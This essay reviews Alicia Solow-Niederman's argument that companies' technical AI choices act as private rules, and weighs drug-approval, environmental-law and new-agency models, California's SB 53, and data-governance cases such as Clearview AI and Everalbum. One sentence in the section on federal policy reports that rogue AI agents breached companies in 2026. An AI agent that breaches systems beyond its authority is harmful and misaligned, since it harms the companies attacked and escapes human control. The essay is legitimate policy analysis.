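# Solow-Niederman's "Administering Artificial Intelligence" and private rule-setting in AI development

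## The argument: how companies' technical choices become public rules

Alicia Solow-Niederman's *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (*Southern California Law Review*, 2020) examines who makes the rules for a technology that private companies mostly build. Solow-Niederman, now a law professor at George Washington University, argues that seemingly technical decisions about AI systems can regulate people's behavior, much as a law or an agency's rule does. Large private firms increasingly make these decisions because they dominate AI development. She warns of an era of private governance, in which companies or other private bodies make rules that in practice direct how people may act or how others treat them.

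Solow-Niederman wrote the article while a fellow at UCLA's law school. In April 2019 the law professor Michael Froomkin led a discussion of her draft at We Robot, a yearly conference on robotics and law. She posted a version online that December, and the journal published the final text in September 2020, although its citation line gives the year as 2019. The article describes the law as it stood in early March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. The conference abstract gives only the warning, and the published abstract adds a remedy, which is to govern the data that companies use to build AI.

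When Solow-Niederman discussed AI in *Holding Algorithms Accountable*, an April 2020 interview from the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, she set superintelligence aside and spoke about machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in large data sets and uses them to make predictions.

### What an agency must do and a company need not

Administrative law governs how public agencies make rules and decisions, and how courts and the public can hold them to account. Its central federal statute in the United States is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. If the Department of Transportation wants to require a new safety feature in cars, it ordinarily has to publish the proposed rule, accept written comments from anyone, and then issue the final rule with its reasons and its answers to the serious objections. A carmaker or consumer group harmed by the rule can sue. The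 court will ask whether Congress gave the department this power, whether the department followed the procedure, and whether it reasoned from the evidence to the result. Lawyers call that last test *reasoned decisionmaking*, and *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000* (2023) is largely about how badly it fits decisions produced by opaque AI systems.

Companies ordinarily have no such duties to the public, because the Act binds federal agencies. A firm that changes how its software scores job applicants does not have to publish a draft, take comments or explain the change, and no court will review whether the evidence reasonably supports the new formula. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also restrains the government and, for most purposes, does not apply to private parties.

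Companies are subject to many other laws, including those on contracts, product liability, consumer protection and discrimination. But a lawsuit under these laws usually comes after the harm and depends on whether the company broke a specific duty. People ordinarily have no chance to argue beforehand that a company's rule is a bad one, though a legislature can impose procedural duties on companies by statute.

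Caputo (2026) argues that since 1887 American law has responded to each growth in the sophistication of government by adding procedure, which has slowed agencies down without securing democratic control over them. If Caputo is right, the accountability that Solow-Niederman fears losing was already incomplete. Even so, comment periods and lawsuits give outsiders a way to challenge agency decisions that they lack when a company chooses a setting in its code.

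### From a design choice to a rule

Solow-Niederman begins by criticizing headlines that say an AI "is learning" or has tricked its creators. She thinks this language does damage because it hides the people who made the choices behind the system. People chose the data, the target (what the system is to predict), and the statistical method, which they adjusted during training. Where the system sorts people into groups, they also chose the thresholds between groups. Attributing these choices to the machine leaves nobody to hold to account. Once we recognize that people made them, we can ask who those people were and what gave them the right.

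The rest of the argument depends on the claim that such choices can "de facto regulate human behavior", meaning that they work as rules in practice although no public body adopted them. One of her examples is a company that trains a hiring tool on the records of its past top performers. If most of those people were men because most of the employees were men, the tool may rank male applicants higher. Women who apply then face something very like a rule against them, though no one at the company wrote it or voted for it. In another example, a decision about passenger comfort affected the safety of pedestrians. By her account, Uber had disabled the automatic braking in a test car in Arizona to get a smoother ride, and the car killed a pedestrian.

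The idea that design can regulate people as law does predates Solow-Niederman's article. Katyal (2022), in *Lex Reformatica*, traces it to Joel Reidenberg, who argued almost twenty-five years earlier that choices about network design and system configuration impose rules on communities just as governments do. Reidenberg called these rules *Lex Informatica*. Solow-Niederman adds the judgement that the stakes are now higher (she sees "a greater potential for physical and social impact than ever before") and an account of the institutions in which people now make these choices.

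Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes a recent case in which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed the configuration of its software so that it could no longer recommend one possible outcome. The agency went through no formal rulemaking, but officers handling individual cases had one fewer option. The change is a nearly pure example of a de facto rule. Because a public agency made it, critics can at least ask whether the law required public notice. If a private vendor had made the same change in a product for landlords or insurers, critics could not have raised that question under administrative law.

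Money and skill are also part of the argument. In the 2019 draft, Solow-Niederman writes that commercial actors dominate research and development and that private resources exceed public investment. In the interview, she gave one figure in support. A body that the transcript calls the "National Select Committee on AI" (presumably the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body) had asked for $2 billion in funding for 2021, which she called "just a pittance" beside what companies were spending. This is thin evidence, because the $2 billion was a request, she gave no figure for private spending, and she acknowledged that there is also classified government research. She also didn't think that money was the only factor.

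Government can also lose expertise through its own actions. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2019) warn that agencies that manage their AI tools poorly may deplete their staff's expertise and widen the technological gap between the public and private sectors. Such an agency would struggle to check a company's choices even if it had the legal power to do so.

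Together, these steps move decisions of public importance out of the public's reach. In the interview, Solow-Niederman worried about a world in which companies sell people "a cool new product" without ever asking whether they wanted their data used to build it. She writes in the 2019 draft that even if government closed the spending gap, a fundamental problem would remain, because coding choices would still operate as policy. The immigration software supports her claim, since the state controlled it and the public still had no chance to be heard.

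This argument is a forecast. Solow-Niederman writes that the "current trajectory" of AI development "augurs" private governance and that the country *risks* losing democratic accountability. She does not say that public law has already lost control, a claim that would be hard to reconcile with the regulation she goes on to propose. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues 2019), an essay she wrote with colleagues at UCLA, helps explain the timing of her warning. It describes a familiar problem in governing technology. Early on, regulators know too little about the effects to act well. By the time the effects are clear, many people have an interest in carrying on as before, and acting has become politically hard.

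The second step, as Solow-Niederman presented it in 2020, lacks a test for telling a de facto rule from an ordinary design decision. Every product steers behaviour a little, but few people would say a film-recommendation engine needs a public comment period. John Villasenor, who interviewed her, pressed her on this by contrasting the film engine with a driverless car. She called it "the million-dollar question", agreed that one size does not fit all, and left the mapping of domains to later work, but she insisted that society should decide how much governance each use needs. Her argument is strongest where a system's output settles something that people already regard as a public matter, such as who goes to jail.

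### Speed, complexity, unpredictability and strategic context

Solow-Niederman argues that AI is unique "even if it is not different in kind". She names three technical attributes that strain the usual tactics of administrative law, which has coped with medicines and pollution.

The most obvious obstacle to agency regulation is that companies can change their algorithms faster than agencies can write rules. A federal rule often takes a year or more to go from proposal to final text, and a company can change its algorithm many times in that period. Companies often have good reason to make these changes, because a system that keeps predicting from stale data gets worse, so an agency that approved one version would soon be supervising a different one.

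The complexity is both human and technical. In the interview, Solow-Niederman listed computer scientists, data scientists, programmers and hardware specialists among the people who shape a single product, along with lawyers and executives, who may influence it as much as the technical specifications do. Each person therefore bears only a small share of the responsibility. Parson and colleagues observe that many prominent systems are so opaque that even experts struggle to understand how they work. As a result, there may be no one who can give a court the reasons it asks for.

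To illustrate unpredictability, Solow-Niederman cites Amelia Bedelia, the housekeeper in American children's books who follows her employers' instructions literally instead of doing what they mean. A cleaning robot told to tidy up as fast as possible may likewise knock over everything in its path. Its designers set the goal but did not foresee what pursuing it would involve. Regulators who write rules in advance face the same difficulty from further away, because they have to anticipate behaviour that surprised the people who built the system.

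None of the three technical attributes is unique to AI. Financial markets are also fast and complex, and ecosystems also surprise the people who manage them. So she considers the attributes together with what she calls strategic context, the institutional settings and incentives that affect how AI develops. In the longer discussion in the essay with Parson, she and her coauthors argue that a technology's effects on society depend on how people develop and apply it, and that studying the device alone reveals little. They propose studying who decides to build, train or deploy a system, what those people want, what resources they have, and how they react to one another.

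The leading AI firms are unusual. Several are so rich and so secure in the markets they dominate that they can fund speculative research far from any product. They also compete for a small pool of gifted researchers, whose scientific ambitions may lead the firm to pursue more than profit. Parson and colleagues do not accuse these firms of bad intent, and they expect the first effects of AI to be mainly beneficial, because people will mostly encounter it in products they choose to buy. But they argue that even a firm that cares about the wider consequences lacks the breadth of view, knowledge and authority to deal with them, so a well-meaning company can end up governing people without being fit to do so.

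### Pretrial risk assessment

The best example of the argument comes from the criminal courts. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a score from a risk assessment tool, which compares the defendant with past defendants and estimates the chance of trouble after release. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* reports that nearly every US state uses some form of risk assessment for bail, sentencing or parole.

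In August 2018, California went further than most by passing Senate Bill 10, which abolished money bail and partly replaced it with a risk algorithm. *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck, 2019) examines the law's tension between one statewide idea of fairness and a tool that suits local conditions. It identifies three technical sources of trouble: proxies, thresholds, and Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data fades or reverses within the individual groups.

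Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but no one can observe that. Records show only whether the police arrested the person again, so developers commonly train the tool on rearrest as a proxy for crime. They must then decide whether to count an arrest if prosecutors never brought a charge or if the legislature has since legalised the conduct.

In a hypothetical example, 40 of every 100 released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence. The police catch 10 of the 40 in the first neighbourhood and 30 in the second, where they patrol more heavily. A tool trained on rearrest as a substitute for reoffending will estimate the risks at 10% and 30%. Both numbers are correct forecasts of rearrest, even though defendants in the two neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate.

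Pretrial risk scores can predict outcomes other than rearrest. Researchers at Harvard Kennedy School recommended that Senate Bill 10 require two separate scores, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new violent or otherwise serious crime, partly because arrest and conviction data may poorly reflect some kinds of minor street crime. Choosing between these outcomes and rearrest means deciding what pretrial detention is for.

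Even if the tool's rearrest forecasts were perfectly accurate, someone would still have to decide which scores should count as a warning to the judge. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the tool accurately sorts defendants into three groups with rearrest risks of 10%, 30% and 50%. County A has 600 defendants in the lowest-risk group, 300 in the middle and 100 in the highest, while county B has 200, 300 and 500. In county A, 540 of the lowest-risk group, 210 of the middle and 50 of the highest will not be rearrested, or 800 people in all. In county B, the figures are 180, 210 and 250, or 640 in all.

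| Invented example | Flag everyone at 30% or above | Flag only the 50% group |
|---|---|---|
| County A: defendants with a flag | 400 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| County A: flags among people the police would not rearrest | 260 of 800 (32.5%) | 50 of 800 (6.25%) |
| County B: defendants with a flag | 800 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| County B: flags among people the police would not rearrest | 460 of 640 (71.9%) | 250 of 640 (39.1%) |

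Raising the threshold from 30% to 50% takes the flag off 300 people in each county. The police would rearrest 90 of them, and removing the flag spares the other 210 a warning that might keep them in jail. The tool's information can't settle whether sparing the 210 is worth missing the 90. That depends on how much weight one gives to liberty and how much to safety, which is the kind of question legislatures debate.

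A second difficulty is that a single statewide threshold of 30% affects the two counties differently. Among people the police would never rearrest, those in county B are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in county A. The tool is equally accurate in both counties, and the gap comes entirely from their different mix of defendants. A state official who pooled the two counties would see a rate of exactly 50%, which is not the rate in either county.

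Setting the threshold at 30% in county A and 50% in county B would bring the error rates closer, to 32.5% and 39.1%. But then a defendant with a 30% risk would be flagged in A and not in B. Treating equal scores equally and having equal error rates are both reasonable ideas of fairness, and here they conflict. Solow-Niederman told Villasenor that there are more than 21 ways to measure fairness statistically and no single policy understanding of which is right.

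Albright studied a real case in which a threshold was introduced separately from the tool. Judges already saw risk predictions before June 2011, but without advice. That month, a new policy began recommending that they set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate predicted risk.

How far a score or recommendation determines the outcome, however, depends on the person reading it. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that if the behaviour they observed also occurs in practice, showing such scores to public servants could by itself shift public policy without democratic deliberation. Esthappan interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found them less easily swayed. They used the scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased other pressures on them, such as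 heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. This weakens any claim that the developer controls court decisions, but it does little to help defendants, because judges can use the scores to back up their own discretion.

Private ownership makes the number harder to challenge. *Privatizing Sentencing* (Nishi, 2019) describes a 2016 Wisconsin case in which an offender asked how the algorithm used in his sentencing worked, and the private developer refused to tell him because the method was a trade secret. An agency that withheld the basis of a rule in this way would risk having a court strike the rule down.

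Yet the public can take back the choice in pretrial scoring, because the power to detain remains with the state throughout. Nishi proposes that legislators strengthen the statutes so that judges can better understand and apply the scores. A legislature could also set the target and the threshold itself, after open debate. In California, Senate Bill 10 was on hold pending a referendum when Solow-Niederman's article went to press, and voters rejected it outright in November 2020.

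## Three public models: drug approval, environmental law and a new AI agency

California's voters had the chance to reject a pretrial algorithm because the state was going to use it. When a private company builds an AI system and sells it to private customers, the public needs some other way to have a say. Solow-Niederman looked for one in fields where American government already supervises technical work done mostly by others. She discussed drug approval and environmental law in her interview with the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, and her article also considers proposals for a new agency. She thought all three models fell short.

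### Drug approval

Premarket approval puts the burden of proof on the company, which may sell a product only after a regulator has accepted its evidence. A drug maker tests a compound in the laboratory and then in people, and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency decides whether they show that the drug is safe and effective for a specified use.

The best-known proposal to treat software this way is Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Tutt, then a lawyer at the Justice Department, wanted a federal agency with final authority over the safety of algorithms, whatever product they were in. He argued that ordinary buyers can't judge a complex algorithm and that courts will struggle to trace a harm to the person responsible. He also argued that some failures, in surgery or on the power grid, could be too serious to leave to lawsuits.

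Tutt draws on the FDA's history. The federal drug law of 1906 set only minimum standards of purity and labelling. In 1937 a manufacturer mixed an antibacterial drug with diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and didn't test the mixture for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and the next year Congress authorised premarket review. Tutt expects algorithms to produce the same pattern of crisis and response, and would rather set up the agency before a crisis.

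Tutt's proposed agency would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are, and it could leave the vast majority alone. Others might face performance standards or disclosure rules, and only certain complex and dangerous ones would need approval. Tutt suggests that the maker of a self-driving car show with 95% confidence that the car would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American traffic deaths in 2012. The agency could also approve a system for limited conditions, such as cruise control only on highways.

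Solow-Niederman thought that drugs and algorithms develop too differently for the FDA analogy to hold, though she called it "very tempting". A drug takes years and a lot of money to develop, and its composition can't easily change once patients are using it. Companies can build algorithms much faster, but they have to keep updating and rechecking them. She called the tension between government pre-clearance and a properly dynamic algorithm "irreconcilable" and thought it impractical to seek clearance again after every tweak.

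Tutt's standard for cars shows how serious the problem is. If fatal accidents happen at random at exactly the permitted rate of 1.13 per hundred million miles, the chance of seeing none in *m* hundred million miles is e^(−1.13*m*), which drops below 5% only when *m* reaches about 2.65. The maker would therefore have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to show, at that 5% threshold, that the car meets the standard. A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would need more than two and a half years. If every software update restarted the count, the maker could hardly update the car. The regulator could let evidence from one version count towards the next, but then it would have to decide which changes are small enough.

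For medical devices, which include much diagnostic software, the FDA can authorise planned changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact, as Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled device* (2024). The agency issued its final guidance in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but Congress wrote such plans into the statute in 2022.

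For example, the maker of a hypothetical program that flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might plan to retrain it every three months on images from more hospitals. The plan would specify how the company tests each new version, the minimum share of collapsed lungs it must catch and the most false alarms it may raise. Only versions that passed could go straight to hospitals. The company would have to apply again if it wanted the program to look for tumours as well.

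The regulator here approves both the product and a procedure for changing it. This answers the practical objection that the product would need constant re-clearance, and it makes "irreconcilable" too strong a word for software with one defined job. Solow-Niederman's broader conclusion still holds, because she rejected drug-style clearance only "as an overarching solution for all algorithms". Tutt never proposed that either, so their positions are closer than they first appear.

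Extending these plans to general-purpose AI would be much harder. The X-ray program has a stated use, so its maker and the FDA can agree on what counts as working. A large language model writes code, answers medical questions and drafts contracts, and a new version may be able to do things its developer never planned. A regulator could instead approve a plan that lists dangerous abilities (such as helping with a cyberattack), sets a test for each, and requires a fresh application when a version scores above a set level. This would accommodate frequent updates, but it would cover only the dangers someone had thought to list, and a model could pass every test and still give bad medical advice.

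Approval has another advantage, however often a product changes. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Developers who needed approval might likewise study their opaque systems more closely. The institute adds that a company has a strong motive to obey a regulator that controls its access to the market, whereas rich technology firms can budget for fines. In *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, it also warns that an approval system could decline into "check-box certification" and give companies chances to capture the regulator, or bend it to their own interests.

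Others object that premarket approval is slow. The opinion piece *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another decade to approve it for high blood pressure. It contrasts the 10–15 years a typical drug needs with the 10–15 months that many AI models last. The comparison exaggerates the delay, because the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, including years of research that no regulator imposed. The piece is more persuasive when it argues that large firms can afford lawyers and withstand delays, while start-ups and university laboratories can't. If so, premarket approval would strengthen the few companies whose dominance worries Solow-Niederman.

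### Environmental law

Solow-Niederman considered environmental law "the most promising analogy", at least in theory. Like officials who manage a river basin, AI regulators would have to act on a complex system while much about it is uncertain and private companies make many of the important decisions.

Solow-Niederman was interested in environmental law that relies on *collaborative governance*, in which public bodies and private firms negotiate regulation and carry it out together, rather than the many environmental laws that simply set a limit and punish whoever exceeds it. The Endangered Species Act provides an example. It generally forbids a company to harm a protected animal, even as a side effect of building houses. But the company can write a conservation plan that states what harm the work will do, how the company will reduce and offset that harm, and how it will pay for this. Federal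 wildlife officials invite public comment on the plan and grant a permit only if it meets the statute's conditions.

Collaboration is appealing for AI because the state can use what companies know about their own systems without first having to match that knowledge. But Solow-Niederman warned that environmental law had shown "a great risk" that companies would not answer adequately for what they did, so that the partnership was not a true one. She argued that whether collaboration works depends on the starting conditions, and in 2020 she thought the United States was "very far" from the right ones. The government was investing too little in AI research to be a strong public voice in the bargaining. She didn't reject collaboration for good, and wanted to learn from its failures in environmental law how to rebalance public and private power.

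Margot Kaminski's *Binary Governance* (2019) makes a more hopeful case. Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, identifies three reasons people want to regulate algorithmic decisions: to protect human dignity, to know whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate, and to prevent error and bias. Kaminski argues that no single approach can address all three, and proposes combining collaborative governance of whole systems with due process rights for individuals. A bank and a regulator might work out together how to test a lending algorithm, while a rejected applicant could still contest the result. Kaminski's model is the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law.

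Kaminski also argues that collaborative governance of algorithms "will fail" without some accountability to the public and to the people affected. Solow-Niederman has a similar fear but proposes a different remedy. Kaminski would build accountability into the arrangement by law, while Solow-Niederman wants to strengthen the public side before the bargaining starts.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025) would change who does the bargaining. It describes co-governance as an arrangement in which ordinary citizens share the power to decide, help set the agenda, and meet regularly over months or years, for example in citizen assemblies. The chapter cites research from Brazil and Taiwan in which public participation improved sanitation and irrigation projects. However, people who share an irrigation canal know who they are and can see whether the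 water arrives. The chapter acknowledges that AI is "perhaps the opposite of a local issue", but argues that everyone will feel its effects and should therefore help govern it. A citizen assembly would suit some AI questions, such as how many people a court should be willing to jail unnecessarily to prevent one crime. It would be less help in judging whether a company's security tests are any good, unless the company had to open its records and someone paid for independent experts.

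#### California's SB 53

California has since put a form of shared regulation into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

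A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what protections it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it secures unreleased models. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, ordinarily within 15 days. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

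Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which may reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large category. AI Now Institute's remark about budgeting for fines seems to apply here, although several violations could cost more and a public lawsuit would also hurt the company's reputation.

The federal government also threatens the law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws.

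In SB 53, the California legislature decided which companies to cover and what counts as a catastrophe, but it left nearly everything else to the company, including how much danger is too much, which tests to run, which protections are enough and whether to release the model. A private company also writes the conservation plan for a wildlife permit and the change control plan for the FDA, but federal officials have to accept those plans before the company can rely on them. No California official has to accept a safety framework. Since a developer breaks the law by departing from its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to word its promises in general terms.

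SB 53 therefore gives Solow-Niederman's doubts considerable support. The state now enforces rules that the companies wrote, with no formal opportunity for the public to comment first. The law only partly satisfies Kaminski's condition. Publication and the attorney general's powers create some public accountability, but people harmed by a model get no new right to contest anything. The law also has none of the three features of co-governance. Still, before it passed, a company could publish a safety policy and quietly drop it. A large developer in California must now explain the change publicly and can be sued for ignoring the policy while it is in force.

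### A new agency

Ryan Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Brookings Institution, 2014) opens with Toyota drivers who said their cars had accelerated unexpectedly. Some experts suspected the software. The federal road safety agency didn't have the expertise to find out, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the electronics in 2011. Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that the country can't keep turning to NASA whenever a machine malfunctions.

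Other bodies also made avoidable mistakes, and they learned any lessons separately. In 2011, Nevada's legislature defined "autonomous vehicles" so broadly that the law would have covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, and it had to repeal the definition. The aviation regulator at first treated drones as a safety issue and paid little attention to privacy.

Calo proposed a small commission of engineers and lawyers to pool this knowledge. It would fund research, advise other agencies and legislators, bring companies and outside groups together, and file briefs in difficult court cases. It would not make or enforce rules, at least at first. Calo thought a general enforcement regime "highly undesirable" so early in the technology's development, but wanted the beginnings of an agency that could one day regulate. Calo conceded that existing offices could do some of the work, but thought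 scattering the expertise among them would make less sense as robots became more common.

Tutt wanted a single agency to have far more power, arguing that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft. If separate agencies regulated the two uses, they could impose different rules on the same code, and neither would benefit from what the other had learned.

Solow-Niederman accepts that sector-by-sector regulation has limits, but in her 2019 draft she wrote that neither an FDA for algorithms nor a robotics commission was "a cross-cutting AI solution". In the published abstract, she calls such agencies "of limited utility in constructing enduring governance solutions". As in her wider argument, her reasons are AI's technical attributes and the private sector's lead in money and expertise, which a new agency would face from the start.

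This argument is stronger against Tutt's agency than against Calo's commission. If government lacks expertise, that is a reason to create a body that can develop it, and a commission that advises every agency could address problems that cut across their areas. A different strategy, such as rules about data, would still need officials who understand the technology to check whether companies comply.

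Solow-Niederman's doubt that an agency would last looks stronger now than in 2020. Tutt's model was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis with a single director whom the president could not freely dismiss. Tutt noted that a court had already found this design unconstitutional. The Supreme Court agreed in 2020, and in 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop most of their work. An AI agency with the same design could lose its power just as quickly after an election.

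The courts have also made a broad mandate less useful. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Tutt wanted Congress to give the agency wide authority so it could respond to unforeseen products, but judges would now decide for themselves how far that authority went. Caputo reads the Court's recent decisions as an effort to shrink administration to a size that generalist overseers can understand, and argues that this sacrifices capability when AI makes more of it necessary.

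Congress has not created a federal AI regulator. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. Others would build on existing offices. VanDyke, in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, favours a role for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House unit that reviews agencies' major rules. VanDyke argues that the office has the breadth to consider how AI systems will interact, and that its requirement for cost-benefit analysis helps to resist regulatory capture.

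The Trump administration has considered something closer to Tutt's idea. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration might require developers to prove advanced models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon softened the message, pledging to empower innovators and "not bureaucracy".

The policy that followed was voluntary. In June 2026 an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The order gave officials no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, the White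 House settled on a framework for testing how well models can hack, as Stanciuc wrote in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Such tests could give officials some of the technical knowledge Calo wanted them to have, but a company can decline to take part. The public also can't judge the tests without reading the framework, which the White House still had not released in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

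## The proposed remedy: governing the data from which AI is built

The White House tests apply to models that companies have already built. Solow-Niederman wants the public to have a say earlier, when companies gather the data. Her remedy is data governance, meaning rules on which data a company may collect and use, for what purpose and under what conditions.

For the hiring tool that learns from a company's past top performers, a regulator of inputs would ask before training who appears in the records and whether those records are a fair basis for predicting who will do well. Regulating outputs would mean waiting until the tool is ranking applicants and then comparing how men and women fare. In her interview with the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, Solow-Niederman mentioned a project to label data sets the way food packets list nutrients, so that people could see what was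 in them.

Solow-Niederman hoped that arguing about data would let people negotiate which values they wanted to protect. She feared that regulating AI itself too aggressively could fail to address the underlying problem. Data rules might also help regulation keep up with changes in the technology, since a rule about which photographs a company may collect applies to every version of its software.

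The remedy is much less developed than the warning. In the published abstract and the interview, Solow-Niederman didn't say whether Congress, an agency or the courts should write the rules, or whether the rules should be bans, licences or consent requirements. She also didn't say how the public would settle its disagreements about values. She told her interviewer that she didn't know "the right overarching governance solution".

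Solow-Niederman doubted that soft law (codes, principles and voluntary standards without binding force) would be enough. "We're drowning in soft law," she said, and she thought it was unclear whose code would bind whom when so many kinds of people work on one product. She thought voluntary standards were more likely to work for technical specifications than for fairness or privacy. But she wanted the government to bring designers together and help them form a professional ethic, which might hold that a photograph isn't available for every use just because it is public.

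Three years later, American policymakers still didn't see data governance as a way to regulate AI, according to Data Governance Hub's *How to Regulate AI Start with the Data* (2023). Public authorities have nonetheless used data rules against AI companies, sometimes under laws written for other technology.

### Clearview AI

Solow-Niederman's example was Clearview AI, an American company that copied photographs from Facebook, LinkedIn, Venmo and other websites without asking the people in them. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint. When a customer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software searches its database for similar faceprints and returns the matching photographs, with links to the pages they came from. By early 2020 the company claimed to have more than three billion images.

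Solow-Niederman was troubled that any company could have done what Clearview did for years, and that only a shared sense that it was wrong had held the others back. Paul Ohm, who reviewed her later work for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that Clearview had no connection to the people it identified. Privacy law that relies on an agreement between a company and its users therefore did little to protect them.

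Illinois had a stronger law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which since 2008 has required companies to get written consent before they collect a faceprint and has let individuals sue. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the act, and in a May 2022 settlement the company agreed never to offer its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

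Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment to settle a separate class action, so it offered the class a 23% ownership stake, then worth about $52 million. The settlement gives the people whose facial images Clearview took a financial interest in the company's success. A federal judge approved it in March 2025 over the objections of 22 state attorneys general.

European regulators relied on the General Data Protection Regulation. The French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the European Union and denies that the regulation applies to it, so the authorities have had trouble collecting. Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million, but a tribunal ruled against the regulator in 2023. The regulator won an appeal on jurisdiction in October 2025, and the case went back to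 the lower tribunal.

The Illinois case is good evidence for Solow-Niederman's approach. Legislators there had decided that people should control their faceprints nearly a decade before Clearview existed, which gave the public a law to enforce. But the 2022 settlement left the company free to sell to police in other states, where legislators had made no such decision.

The European Union has since gone further with its AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. This rule comes very close to what Solow-Niederman proposed, because lawmakers ruled out a source of data for a particular kind of system in advance. It took effect in February 2025, five years too late for Clearview, and regulators would face the same difficulty enforcing it abroad.

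### Everalbum and the deletion of models

In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, announced a settlement requiring Everalbum, the California company behind the photo storage app Ever, to give up its face recognition model, which a fine alone would have let it keep. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, although it was on by default for most of them. It also alleged that the company had combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public data sets to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses, and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them.

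The final order of May 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photographs, along with the faceprints of users who had not expressly consented. Everalbum also had to delete any model or algorithm it had developed, even partly, with biometric information from Ever's users.

The last requirement matters because a model works just as well after the developer deletes the photographs used to train it. During training, the developer runs the photographs through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until it recognises faces well. Each photograph slightly changes many parameters that the others also change, so nobody can simply pick out its contribution. The surest way to remove that contribution is to discard the model and train a new one without the photograph.

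Suppose a company trains a model on a million photographs, 20,000 of which it obtained improperly. It loses very little if it has to delete only those 20,000, but if it has to delete the model, it also loses the work it did with the other 980,000. That risk gives it a strong reason to check where its data came from before training begins, which is when Solow-Niederman wants the important decisions made.

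The remedy can still arrive too late. The FTC said Everalbum had built its data sets between 2017 and 2019, and the order came about two years later. By then the company had renamed itself Paravision, and it said its newest model used no data from Ever's users.

A deeper limitation is that the FTC's case was mainly about deception. A company that openly told its users it would train on their photographs would have been much harder to pursue. The government was largely holding a company to its own promises, as with the safety frameworks in California's SB 53.

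The FTC continued to use model deletion after Everalbum. In 2022 it required the diet company WW to delete algorithms that used children's data, and in 2023 it imposed similar terms on Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The companies settled, so judges had little occasion to decide the limits of the FTC's power to order deletion.

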